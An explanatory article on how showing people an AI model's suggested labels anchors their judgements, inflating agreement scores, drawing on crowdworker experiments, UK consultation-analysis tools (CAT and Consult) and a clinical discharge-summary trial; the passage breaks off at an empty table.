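The material came from two sets of recorded community conversations. In New York in 2022, small groups talked about help during the COVID-19 pandemic and how they had decided about vaccines. In Boston in 2021, residents talked about problems in marginalised communities before a mayoral election. Each set had its own codebook, with 20 labels for New York and 41 for Boston. The researchers drew 200 quotations from each set, and the quotations averaged roughly a hundred words.

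The researchers hired 410 crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay. (The number is 350 in the conference version's abstract.) Most labelled 20 quotations each, and five people labelled each quotation, which produced over 7,000 annotations. A label counted as the group's answer if at least three of the five chose it.

A control group saw only the quotations and the codebook. Three other groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the New York quotations. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers then repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They also repeated it with GPT-4's suggestions for the Boston quotations, using a new control group.

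### What the suggestions changed

For each quotation, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose. The control group never saw those suggestions, so its figures show how often people chose the same labels on their own.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen, control group | Share chosen, groups that saw suggestions |
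|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the group with highlighted labels. People in that group could accept a label by doing nothing, whereas people who saw a list had to find and select each one. Telling people that the list came from AI made little difference. With Llama's suggestions, majorities chose 65% of the suggested labels, fewer than with GPT-4's.

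The suggestions didn't save time. The control group averaged 54 seconds on each New York quotation, and the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds. Those groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers.

Each annotator also answered two test questions about quotations with an obvious label. People failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers chose questions that almost everyone in an earlier trial had answered the same way, in order to detect people who were clicking at random. Because the labels were obvious, the questions couldn't show whether a careful annotator was accepting too many doubtful labels.

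### How reviewed labels raise a model's score

To measure how well a model labels text, a team needs a reference set of correct labels. It may ask people to review the model's own suggestions because that seems quicker than labeling from scratch. The experiment shows how this affects F1, the measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a model applies one label to 20 of 100 quotations. People working alone apply it to 10, including 6 of the model's 20. Against their labels, the model's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 is 0.40. A second group reviews the model's suggestions, keeps 14 of the 20 and adds 2, so the new reference set has 16 labelled quotations. Precision is now 14/20, recall is 14/16, and F1 is 0.78. The model's output is the same in both calculations, so F1 rises only because the second reference set is closer to that output.

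Schroeder and colleagues found a change of almost this size. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 across the New York codebook when measured against the control group's majority labels. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The increase varied across the codebook. GPT-4's F1 went from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust and relationships with community organisations, but was 0.81 both times for discussion of life after the pandemic.

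The 0.47 suggests the model often applied labels differently from people, which is a reason to look at the disagreements before using it. A reader who saw only the 0.79 would probably think the model was good enough to use with light checking.

Agreement between people can be distorted in the same way. Researchers often ask two or more people to label the same passages and treat close agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable. If everyone starts from the same suggestions, some of that agreement comes from the suggestions. Adding a third or fourth reviewer won't fix this unless the new reviewer labels the passages without seeing the suggestions.

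### From 4 mentions to 19

The New York codebook had three labels for personal motives behind a vaccine decision. In the control group's majority labels, "Not wanting to get the virus" appeared 21 times, "Getting back to normal" 16 times, and "Basing decisions on data" 4 times. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, "Basing decisions on data" appeared 19 times and tied for second with "Getting back to normal". GPT-4's F1 for the label rose from 0.36 to 0.81.

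A health department would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels, although the quotations were the same and a report on either set could truthfully state that five people had read them all. With 4 mentions in 200 quotations, data looks like a minor influence, and the department might spend its money on clinics or conversations with trusted local people. With 19 mentions, publishing clear figures on safety and effectiveness looks like a better investment.

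Part of the difficulty is that the label has unclear boundaries. The codebook defines it as considering data, research or evidence when choosing whether to get vaccinated. Someone who describes reading studies about heart problems clearly qualifies. Someone who says (to invent an example) "I waited until my cousins had it and they were fine" has also considered evidence of a kind, but many people would label that as the influence of family. A broad reading of the definition therefore produces many more cases than a narrow one, and a list of suggestions can move a whole group from one reading to the other without anyone deciding to change the definition.

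### Accepted errors, or labels people had missed?

The control group's labels may not be correct, so the shift does not necessarily mean that seeing the model's labels made people's own labels worse. Anchoring would still produce this pattern, because people who see a plausible label look for a reason to keep it and find one.

At least some of the suggestions were poor. In a screenshot in the paper, a speaker praises a local organisation with the words "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that". The suggested label is "Employers", which the codebook reserves for a workplace that influenced someone's health decisions, but the speaker doesn't mention a health decision. The paper doesn't report how many annotators accepted this suggestion, but GPT-4's F1 for "Employers" rose from 0.50 to 0.91 once people had seen its labels.

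The other explanation is that people working alone overlook some labels that belong when they choose from 20 for one quotation after another. A suggestion may draw their attention to a label they would have missed. The majority rule makes these omissions worse for the control group. If each of five people independently has a 40% chance of choosing a label, at least three will choose it only 32% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 60%, at least three will choose it 68% of the time. So a moderate change in individual choices can produce a large change in the group's labels, whether the extra choices are right or wrong.

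The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compares one group of crowdworkers with another and has no independent record of which labels were correct. Agreement within the control group was low to moderate, so their labels are an unreliable standard. Comparing the people who saw GPT-4's labels with those who saw Llama's would help a little. If both groups were mostly noticing correct labels, their final labels should resemble each other more closely than the two models' suggestions do. A better test would be to have someone who knows the New York programme judge whether the 15 or so extra quotations under "Basing decisions on data" belong there, without knowing how they got there. This is feasible because the researchers released their data.

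Planted errors would give a more direct answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They thought an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. An experiment on anchoring needs a control group as well as planted errors, however. Everyone in this one saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have made by themselves.

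Planted errors can also involve bad reasoning. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 students eight AI suggestions each for improving a research proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, including an invented theory and a wrong conclusion from possible results. Students who only had to click accept or reject accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Those who also had to write a short reason for each decision accepted 41%, and they accepted sound suggestions about as often as the others. Most students who rejected the wrong conclusion could explain what was wrong with its logic. But many who accepted flawed suggestions gave reasons like "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", which they could have written without checking the suggestion. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions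 was about two minutes without written reasons and about five minutes with them.

These results make it hard to believe that everyone in the New York experiment was simply recognizing correct labels. We can't use them to estimate what proportion were, because adopting advice on one's own essay is a different task from labelling someone else's words.

Expert adjudication would test the New York labels directly, by having a specialist judge the competing labels without knowing who or what produced them. In the study of teachers' messages by Liu and colleagues, a blind judge found both kinds of mistake, and the balance depended on the model. When the judge had a preference, it was for people's labels over those of GPT-4o, the oldest model, about 60% of the time. In the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, the judge preferred the model's labels about 59% of the time, although that difference could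 be due to chance.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 date from 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably suggest better labels, so more of the shift in people's labels might be improvement, but a team still couldn't tell how much from the shift alone. A single adjudicator won't always be able to settle which label is right, either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A panel would at least show which texts have no settled label.

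### Experts who saw the model's topics first

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject. An earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to prevent this influence. Choi and colleagues recruited four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews with people who shape AI policy in India.

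In the first stage, two of the experts read transcripts and drew up topic lists by themselves. They found 14 and 21 topics, and their combined list had 27. The other two started with 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended with a combined list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and added few new ones. All four then agreed on a final list of 20.

Five of those 20 topics had no counterpart in GPT-4's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. None of them took up much of the transcripts, but the experts strongly defended keeping policing and surveillance. A reviewer who began with the model's list would have had to notice that that topic was missing. Each side had only two people, so individual habits could explain some of the difference in list length. The gaps in GPT-4's list are stronger evidence because all four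 experts agreed that the missing topics mattered.

In the second stage, each expert labelled one new transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels in view. Average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they could see its labels. Using the experts' labels as the reference, GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. One expert's agreement barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.62, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. These individual figures are rough because each expert's two scores came from different transcripts.

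Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got faster. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 133.5%. That average excludes one expert because of interruptions. Another expert raised it a lot by going from 87 to 330 words a minute, while a third went only from 110 to 130. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. As in the later experiment, however, nobody judged independently whether the labels the experts accepted were right.

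No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the crowdworker experiment with experts on a similar scale. The few small tests don't all find a large effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people reviewed a model's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was only slightly lower when they labelled without seeing the model's answers, though the work took about 50% longer. In a pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), expert annotators broke scientific papers down into the earlier advances they depended on. Some consulted a model, but only after reading the paper and drafting their own answer. Pairs of annotators agreed about equally often with or without a model's help. This is consistent with the idea that drafting first protects people's judgment, but the pilot didn't test that idea because nobody saw the model's answer before drafting.

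*ROBoto2* (2025), which describes a system for rating the risk of bias in clinical trials, says that showing experts the model's ratings probably biased its evaluation of the system.

### Recording a judgment before showing the model's

To find out whether a person and a model agree, the person has to record a judgment before seeing the model's answer. An experiment on judging criminal cases shows that recording the judgment matters as much as making it first.

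Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements in three cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one case, a fictitious AI system gave the opposite answer to the one the statements supported. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the answer first. In the other two cases, the AI was right, and 35.1% of the people who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's answers first.

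The people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change their own. Afterwards, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's answer from the start. Few people in either group endorsed the AI's answer outright (25 of 150 overall). Another 67 chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's answer.

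Asking people for a first judgment therefore did not clearly protect their final one from the model's influence. A team that overwrites the first labels loses the better evidence of the person's independent judgment. It should lock those labels before showing the model's, then log any changes with a reason. It should calculate F1 and other agreement scores from the locked set. The revised set may well be better for the analysis itself, because it can include labels the person had overlooked.

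*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeling process at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators decided what short sentences revealed about a speaker, such as age group or diet, before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements with the model and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The model helped find cases that people had overlooked. But the annotators weren't completely independent of the model, because the team had used GPT-4o to help refine the annotators' guidelines.

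Working this way gives up much of the time that the model was supposed to save. At the speeds in Choi and colleagues' study, forty transcripts of 8,000 words each would take about 55 hours to label unaided and 24 with suggestions. Comparing the two sets and resolving the differences would take longer still. For short quotations, the loss of time may be small, since the crowdworkers without suggestions were, if anything, the quickest group. Unaided work also has faults. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that even trained experts get tired, label inconsistently and miss important details.

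A team that can't label everything before seeing the model's labels can do so for a random sample. Labelling four of the forty transcripts would take between five and six hours and give a rough idea of how the model compares with a person on common labels, but it would be of little use for rare ones. "Basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 of 200 quotations in the control group, so a sample of 20 would most likely contain none. For labels like that, the team should add a mix of passages that the model gave the label and similar ones that it didn't, and ask people to judge them without knowing which are which. The extra passages should stay out of any overall score because they don't represent the whole set.

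Other arrangements keep a model in the process but reduce its influence. In the nugget paper's proposal, experts first write down what information matters, and the model then searches for it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion, arguing that people can't simply defer when they have to choose. That should help when one output is right, but it gives less protection against an error or omission that both outputs share. A reviewer who has read the passage first has a better chance of noticing such a problem.

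## Civil servants checking machine-sorted consultation responses

A public consultation invites anyone to comment on a proposed policy, usually by answering open questions in their own words. The UK government runs about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Departments are unlikely to have people label that many answers before seeing a model's labels, so officials mostly check labels a model has already chosen. Two government teams have published detailed figures on this work.

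A team at the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers the tool's development and first live uses. The Incubator for AI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a similar tool, Consult, for use across government.

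### Where people step in

Both tools work in two stages. In theme generation, a model reads the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes that serves as a codebook. In theme mapping, a model takes the responses one at a time and marks which of those themes each mentions.

CAT uses Google's Gemini models to go through the responses several times, each time in a different random order, and propose themes, then merges the duplicates. It also lists "golden insights", which are points that few people make but that could matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and compare them with the list of themes. They can reword, merge, split, delete or add themes, and they write a comment to justify each one they keep. Several models then label each response with themes, and a majority vote decides each label. Officials don't have to check these labels, although they read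 some responses later to choose quotations for the report.

Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2025, according to the official record DSIT published that month. The policy team signs off the themes, using example responses for each. In the published evaluations, reviewers then checked the themes mapped to each response.

The two kinds of theme review catch different errors. Example responses show whether a theme has support, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing theme because the tool chose them to illustrate themes already on the list. Reviewers can find missing themes by reading a random sample of responses.

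### Blind and live tests of the transport tool

The department tested CAT in two ways. In the blind comparison, people and CAT analysed the same responses separately. In the live pilots, officials started from CAT's output and changed what they disagreed with, and the department compared the original output with the amended version.

| | Blind comparison | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Theme recall | 75% | 90% |
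| Theme precision | 50% | 91% |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mapping precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mapping recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Material for the theme test | 11 questions, 9,100 responses | 32 questions, 198,000 responses |
| Material for the mapping test | the same 11 questions | 7 questions, 720 responses |

Precision changed much more than recall. Half of CAT's themes in the blind comparison matched nothing on the human lists, whereas officials in the live pilots removed or substantially reworded only about 9%. The unmatched themes could be inventions, minor points or real themes the human analysts had missed, but the department did not sort them into these groups. Anchoring could also have raised precision in the pilots by leading officials to keep themes they would not have proposed themselves.

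Live recall falls only when an official adds a theme, so themes that both CAT and the official overlooked do not lower it. In the pilot on driving-test bookings, officials added no main themes to any of six questions with about 25,600 responses each, which gave a recall of 100%. Recall would also have been 100% if CAT had missed themes and the officials had not noticed. The Department for Transport argues that human review brings the chance of finding every true main theme close to 100%, but in the live pilots the reviewers decided which themes counted as true.

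Both tests include responses to one call for ideas on a national transport strategy, and comparing only those responses removes some of the differences between the tests. On the call's three blind questions, CAT's recall averaged 75% and its precision 60%. On the 19 live questions, recall was 84% and precision 89%. The gap in recall is smaller for this material, at 9 percentage points, but the gap in precision is still 29 points.

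Even this doesn't isolate anchoring, because the two tests measured matches differently. In the blind comparison, a language model decided whether two themes meant the same thing, and its F1 on that task was only 0.8. The live score depended on what officials chose to edit. The other material differed in more ways. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from crowdworkers recruited online, and other crowdworkers labelled the answers, while social researchers checked the live mapping. The team also upgraded the models and improved the method before two of the live pilots, including the one on driving tests, which supplied six of the seven questions in the live mapping test. Some of the rise from 0.75 to 0.93 is probably real improvement. Some is also likely to be anchoring, given the controlled experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, but these figures can't show how much.

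The department's researchers may have produced a similar gap without any AI. For one blind question, two of them labelled 50 responses separately, and their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, they saved time by having one researcher label everything and the other review a tenth of the labels. Agreement was then 0.99, apparently also measured by kappa. The first question may have been harder, but people who review a colleague's labels also tend to leave them unchanged.

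### "Read too much between the lines"

Researchers who disagreed with CAT's live mapping said it had sometimes "read too much between the lines", applying a related theme without enough direct evidence in the response. Hill and colleagues found the same over-reading in "quiet resignation". In a few cases, the researchers said CAT had got "the wrong end of the stick", for example by misreading the sentiment, which in a consultation can mean that a person's objection is counted as support.

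Suppose someone writes "I gave up and booked a test 80 miles away". Labelling this as a complaint about long waiting times would read too much into it, because the distance might have been the only problem. The label is tempting because so many other people complain about waiting, and a reviewer who has just read fifty such complaints may well find it natural.

Live precision of 0.96 suggests that over-reading was rare, but blind precision was 0.71, so CAT applied many labels that independent annotators had not. The annotators had probably overlooked some of these labels. Others may be over-readings of the kind reviewers accept when they see them already applied. Expert judges who didn't know where the labels came from could separate the two.

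One CAT user suggested telling reviewers about the tool's known weaknesses so they could watch for them. The department also looked for a way to direct reviewers to doubtful labels. It examined the probabilities the model attached to its answers, hoping they would be lower for wrong labels, but they were close to 100% every time, even for labels that reviewers judged wrong. The team instead proposes measuring how much the voting models disagree.

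CAT gives users a confidence interval for the share of responses that mention each theme. It draws 1,000 random resamples from the labelled responses and measures how much the share varies. The department explains that the interval describes sampling uncertainty, but every resample contains the same labelling errors. If CAT's mapping had the blind precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.90, it would apply labels about 1.27 times as often as people did (0.90 ÷ 0.71). It would then find a theme in roughly 12.7% of 25,600 responses when people had found it in 10%, with an interval from 12.3% to 13.1%. Those averages won't hold for every theme, but the example shows that a narrow interval can exclude the figure human analysts would have reached.

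### Consult at the Department for Work and Pensions

The largest published review of this kind covered a consultation on reforming disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed Consult's labels for 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two people separately checked each of 17,000 responses, and in the second, one person checked each of the other 70,738.

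| | Consult and a reviewer (second phase) | Two reviewers (first phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels | 73% | 65% |
| Average F1 | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The team concludes from these figures that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other. But every reviewer in both phases started from Consult's answer. The screen showed the response next to a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and the reviewer changed the ticks or saved them as they were.

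A hypothetical example shows why this favours Consult. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, the first reviewer adds C, and the second removes B.

| Labels compared | F1 |
|---|---|
| Consult (A, B) and first reviewer (A, B, C) | 0.80 |
| Consult (A, B) and second reviewer (A) | 0.67 |
| First reviewer (A, B, C) and second reviewer (A) | 0.50 |

Each reviewer's labels differ from Consult's by one set of changes and from the other reviewer's by two. Consult therefore gets the best scores, but this isn't evidence that its labels are right. It would have the same advantage if its first answer were mediocre, provided the reviewers made few changes and did not all make the same ones.

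By the same logic, if two people each keep the labels on 73% of responses and make their changes independently, both will keep the labels on only about 53% (0.73 × 0.73). The reported 65% is higher, so the reviewers may often have agreed on what to change. That would make their corrections more credible than the comparison with Consult implies.

A second problem is that the two columns come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. Scores can differ greatly between phases, as they did for responses from a separate campaign. In the first phase, Consult's F1 with the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below their 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, on the same three questions, its F1 with a single reviewer was about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. Clearer themes, different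 responses or a change in how people reviewed could have contributed, and any of these could also affect the comparison of 0.816 with 0.710. The campaign's first phase also shows that people who see a model's labels don't always keep them.

Reviewers of the main consultation added 19,047 labels in the second phase and removed 6,498. The team interpreted this to mean that people were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. The number of additions shows that reviewers were clearly looking for omissions, but the ratio may also mean that people find it easier to add a label than to reject an existing one. In CAT's blind comparison, the tool applied more labels than people did. The tools and responses were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

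Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. Responses that took between 10 and 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take about 8 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves up to 12 seconds to compare the response with the list of themes. This may be enough for "make the forms shorter", but it is very little for an account of living with a disability that touches on several themes indirectly. Reviewers spent more time on longer responses, and those that took more than a minute averaged 70 words.

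A check for bias had the same limitation as the rest of the review. Reviewers changed labels on 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who didn't. These similar rates suggest that the errors reviewers noticed were not concentrated in one group, but they can't show whether reviewers missed more errors in one group than the other. The transport department's check is stronger here because its annotators hadn't seen CAT's labels. Across 3,612 answers, respondents' characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. However, all the respondents came from an online recruitment platform, so they may have written more fluently than the general public.

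### Earlier tests of Consult

Before the live trials, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct labels. The advisers did better than Consult in this small test. Their labels matched the senior colleague's on 70% to 73% of themes, compared with 62% for Consult's. The advisers agreed with each other on 62%. DSIT doesn't say whether anyone saw Consult's labels first, but the advisers' mistakes included skipping responses and entering labels in the wrong place, which suggests they worked from scratch.

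Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had about 2,000 responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that six reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, added 1,671 labels and removed 763. The average F1 was 0.76, and the median review time was 23 seconds per response. The UK government's public account said that experts "manually reviewed every response too". They did so by amending Consult's labels, but a reader could easily think they had analysed the responses independently.

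The Scottish reviewers also found that the list of themes was incomplete. They used "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times, and they added it to 14% of responses. Some of these labels were mistakes or a way to record a negative answer, but others marked themes missing from the list. Consult rarely flagged such responses, so people had to find most of them.

Many of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before Consult and the officials shortened it. The officials had found sign-off exhausting. They first saw three example responses for each theme, asked for more and got ten, and each round of changes was as hard as the last. Afterwards they told Makinson and colleagues that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. This is evidence that reviewers can make a model's output worse, but it would be risky to generally advise reviewers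 to change less, because the officials reached that view after working through Consult's labels for the whole consultation.

At the Department for Work and Pensions, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses "None of the above", which the team takes as a sign that the list covered the common themes. But 4.5% of 70,738 is about 3,200 responses, and someone would have to read them to find out whether they contain hundreds of separate remarks or a few themes missing from the list.

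A review of the water sector used Consult on some of its more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 between the groups. It also says that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. If agreement means identical labels, Consult can have matched both groups at most 55% of the time, because whenever it did, they also matched each other. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore at most 69%, the mean of 83% and 55%. That is 14 points above the groups' agreement with each other, half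 the 28-point gap between the published figures.

Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which would be enough time to check about 4,000 answers at 20 seconds each. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, had its policy experts read each long submission from water companies, regulators and charities. This was sensible, since one such document can contain more evidence than hundreds of short answers.

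Consult is still not in general use. In July 2026 the UK government's *Consult* (2026) offered departments a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity, with a full rollout planned for 2027. As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* said the team was testing the tool on a small number of live consultations.

### Do the labelling errors matter?

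The two teams can reasonably defend their methods. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share who mention a theme is weak evidence of wider public opinion, and a rare point may matter more to the policy than a common one. The transport department tells analysts in its guidance to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. A modest number of wrong labels does little harm to that kind of summary as long as the order of the themes is about right.

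The order of themes changed very little when reviewers amended Consult's labels. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. The calculation excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, since small changes in their counts can move them a long way. But the Department for Work and Pensions lists the top ten themes for most questions in its published response. For 11 of the 17 questions in the evaluation, fewer than ten themes met the 5% threshold, so a top ten would include themes whose movement the team didn't measure.

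Small changes in the counts can also change which theme ranks first. On one Scottish question, Consult assigned 318 responses to theme A and 277 to theme B. After the review, B had 329 and A had 250. A report that described both as major themes would still be correct, but one that named A as the public's "main concern" would need correcting.

These comparisons also depend on reviewers who had seen Consult's labels. CAT's blind comparison supports the defence better. The correlation between its ranking of themes and the human ranking averaged 0.86, where 1 means identical order. It fell to 0.51 on one question, which the department attributes to many themes having nearly equal counts. On a question like that, a report shouldn't draw conclusions from the order of themes, whoever did the labelling.

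Both teams also argue that experts disagree, so no tool could score 1. They are right, and this justifies comparing a tool with agreement between people, but the value of the comparison depends on the people and the conditions. The transport department concludes that CAT generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. On the eight crowdworker questions, kappa was between 0.34 and 0.54 for pairs of people, and CAT's scores were equal or slightly higher. Two other questions used professional researchers. On one, CAT scored 0.92 against 0.75 between people, but its score came from reviewers who had amended its labels. On the other, where the researchers worked without seeing CAT's labels, CAT scored 0.60 and the researchers 0.77. This is the fairest comparison with professionals in the evaluation, but 50 responses to a single question aren't enough to show that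 CAT is worse than they are.

The transport department spends most of its reviewers' time checking themes, because a theme missing from the list can't be assigned to any response, whereas a wrong label affects only one. It therefore accepts some errors in matching responses to themes and asks officials to read a random sample for themes that CAT has missed. The plan's weakness is that officials won't read most of the responses. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI and still give every response proper consideration.

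### How many responses to read for missed themes

Suppose a share p of responses mention a theme that the tool has missed. The chance that one randomly chosen response doesn't mention it is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n responses mention it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of meeting the theme at least once needs to bring that down to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

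For a theme in 5% of responses, the result is 58.4, so the reviewer has to read 59 responses. CAT's users reported that the theme review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. At that rate, reviewing 59 would take about an hour and a half.

| Share of responses that mention the theme | Responses to read | Time for one question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 1.6 hours |
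| 2% | 149 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 80 hours |

The times are approximate, because users reported taking anywhere from 45 minutes to 5 hours per 100 responses. The total number of responses hardly affects the chance of finding a theme unless the sample is a large part of that total. Reading 59 responses gives about the same chance of finding a theme that appears in 5% of all responses whether 5,000 or 100,000 people responded.

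These figures support spending time on themes. Counting the double review, the 125 people who checked Consult made 104,738 checks. At the median of 19 seconds per check, this took about 550 hours, and probably more because some responses took much longer. Reading 299 responses to each of the 17 questions would take about 136 hours at the transport rate. In about a quarter of the time, the department could have had a 95% chance of encountering any given theme held by 1% of respondents. The large review was still useful for deciding whether Consult was good enough to use, but repeating it in every future consultation would be a slow way to look for missing themes.

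The formula covers one theme at a time. If a question has 15 themes, each in 5% of responses and independent of the others, a sample of 59 responses has a 47% chance of including them all. Raising the chance to 95% takes 111 responses.

The Department for Transport reached a similar number by simulation. Its team generated 200,000 imaginary consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, simulated a reviewer reading a random sample from each, and recorded whether the sample contained at least 95% of the themes. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how many responses a reviewer should read. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, where each theme appears in at least 5% of responses and no response contains more than five themes, the estimate is 120 responses, which would take 3.2 hours to read at the reported rate.

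The department describes its method as Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with an estimate and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Here the calculator supplies the starting estimate, but the reviewer uses judgment to revise it. A reviewer who finds themes that CAT missed keeps reading until no new ones appear, the point qualitative researchers call saturation. The advice is sensible, although the 95% applies only to the starting estimate and depends heavily on the assumed 5% minimum.

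Reviewers can get a more exact stopping rule by running the formula in reverse. A reviewer who reads 120 random responses and finds nothing outside the list can be 95% confident that missed themes appear in at most about 2.5% of responses. With 25,600 responses, that could still be around 630 people.

Both methods assume that reviewers will recognise a missing theme when they read it. But reviewers have the tool's list beside them, and it is easiest to put an unfamiliar point under the nearest existing theme. If they notice a missing theme only 60% of the time (an invented figure), they need to read 99 responses for a 95% chance of catching a 5% theme, and 498, which takes more than 13 hours, for a 1% theme. A single mention can also look like one person's odd remark, and a reviewer needs to read 93 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a 5% theme at least twice. It would help reviewers to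 read the first few dozen responses and write down the themes they suggest before opening the tool's list.

Reading responses at random is a poor way to find golden insights. If ten people out of 25,600 make an important point, an official would have to read about 6,600 responses, which would take 177 hours, for a 95% chance of finding even one of them. So the 100% recall for golden insights in the driving-test pilot can't show that CAT found all the rare points. Officials can check that the listed insights are genuine by opening the responses behind them. To look for others, they would do better to search for particular words or read every response from certain groups, such as disability organisations.

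Campaigns create a similar problem. Of the 50,114 responses that the Independent Water Commission received, all but 1,769 came through campaigns by four organisations. A random sample of 59 from the whole set would include about two of those 1,769. Reviewers should therefore sample each group separately, taking at least 59 responses from outside the campaigns.

Officials can read every response to a small consultation. The transport department's call for evidence on net zero ports drew about 34 responses per question, averaging 260 words, and the team read them all. They added no themes to CAT's list and removed or substantially reworded about 3% of those on it. Seeing the list may have anchored their judgement, but they didn't miss any themes by leaving responses unread.

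## Doctors correcting drafts written from patient records

The officials who checked consultation labels left a record of every change they made, but nobody knows how many wrong labels they missed. Medical researchers have come closer to counting the errors that reviewers miss, because a hospital record sets out what staff observed and did. A second reader can compare a model's draft with the record, list the statements the record doesn't support, and see which ones remained after a doctor reviewed the draft.

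*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children to one of two ways of producing discharge documents, which tell families and other doctors what happened and what to do next. In one group, staff assembled the documents from standard templates. In the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a clinician reviewed and signed it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 with model drafts and 59 without.

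The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The researchers counted two kinds of error, and the clinicians were much better at catching one than the other.

| Error in the draft | Number present | Number corrected | Catch rate | Left in the signed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
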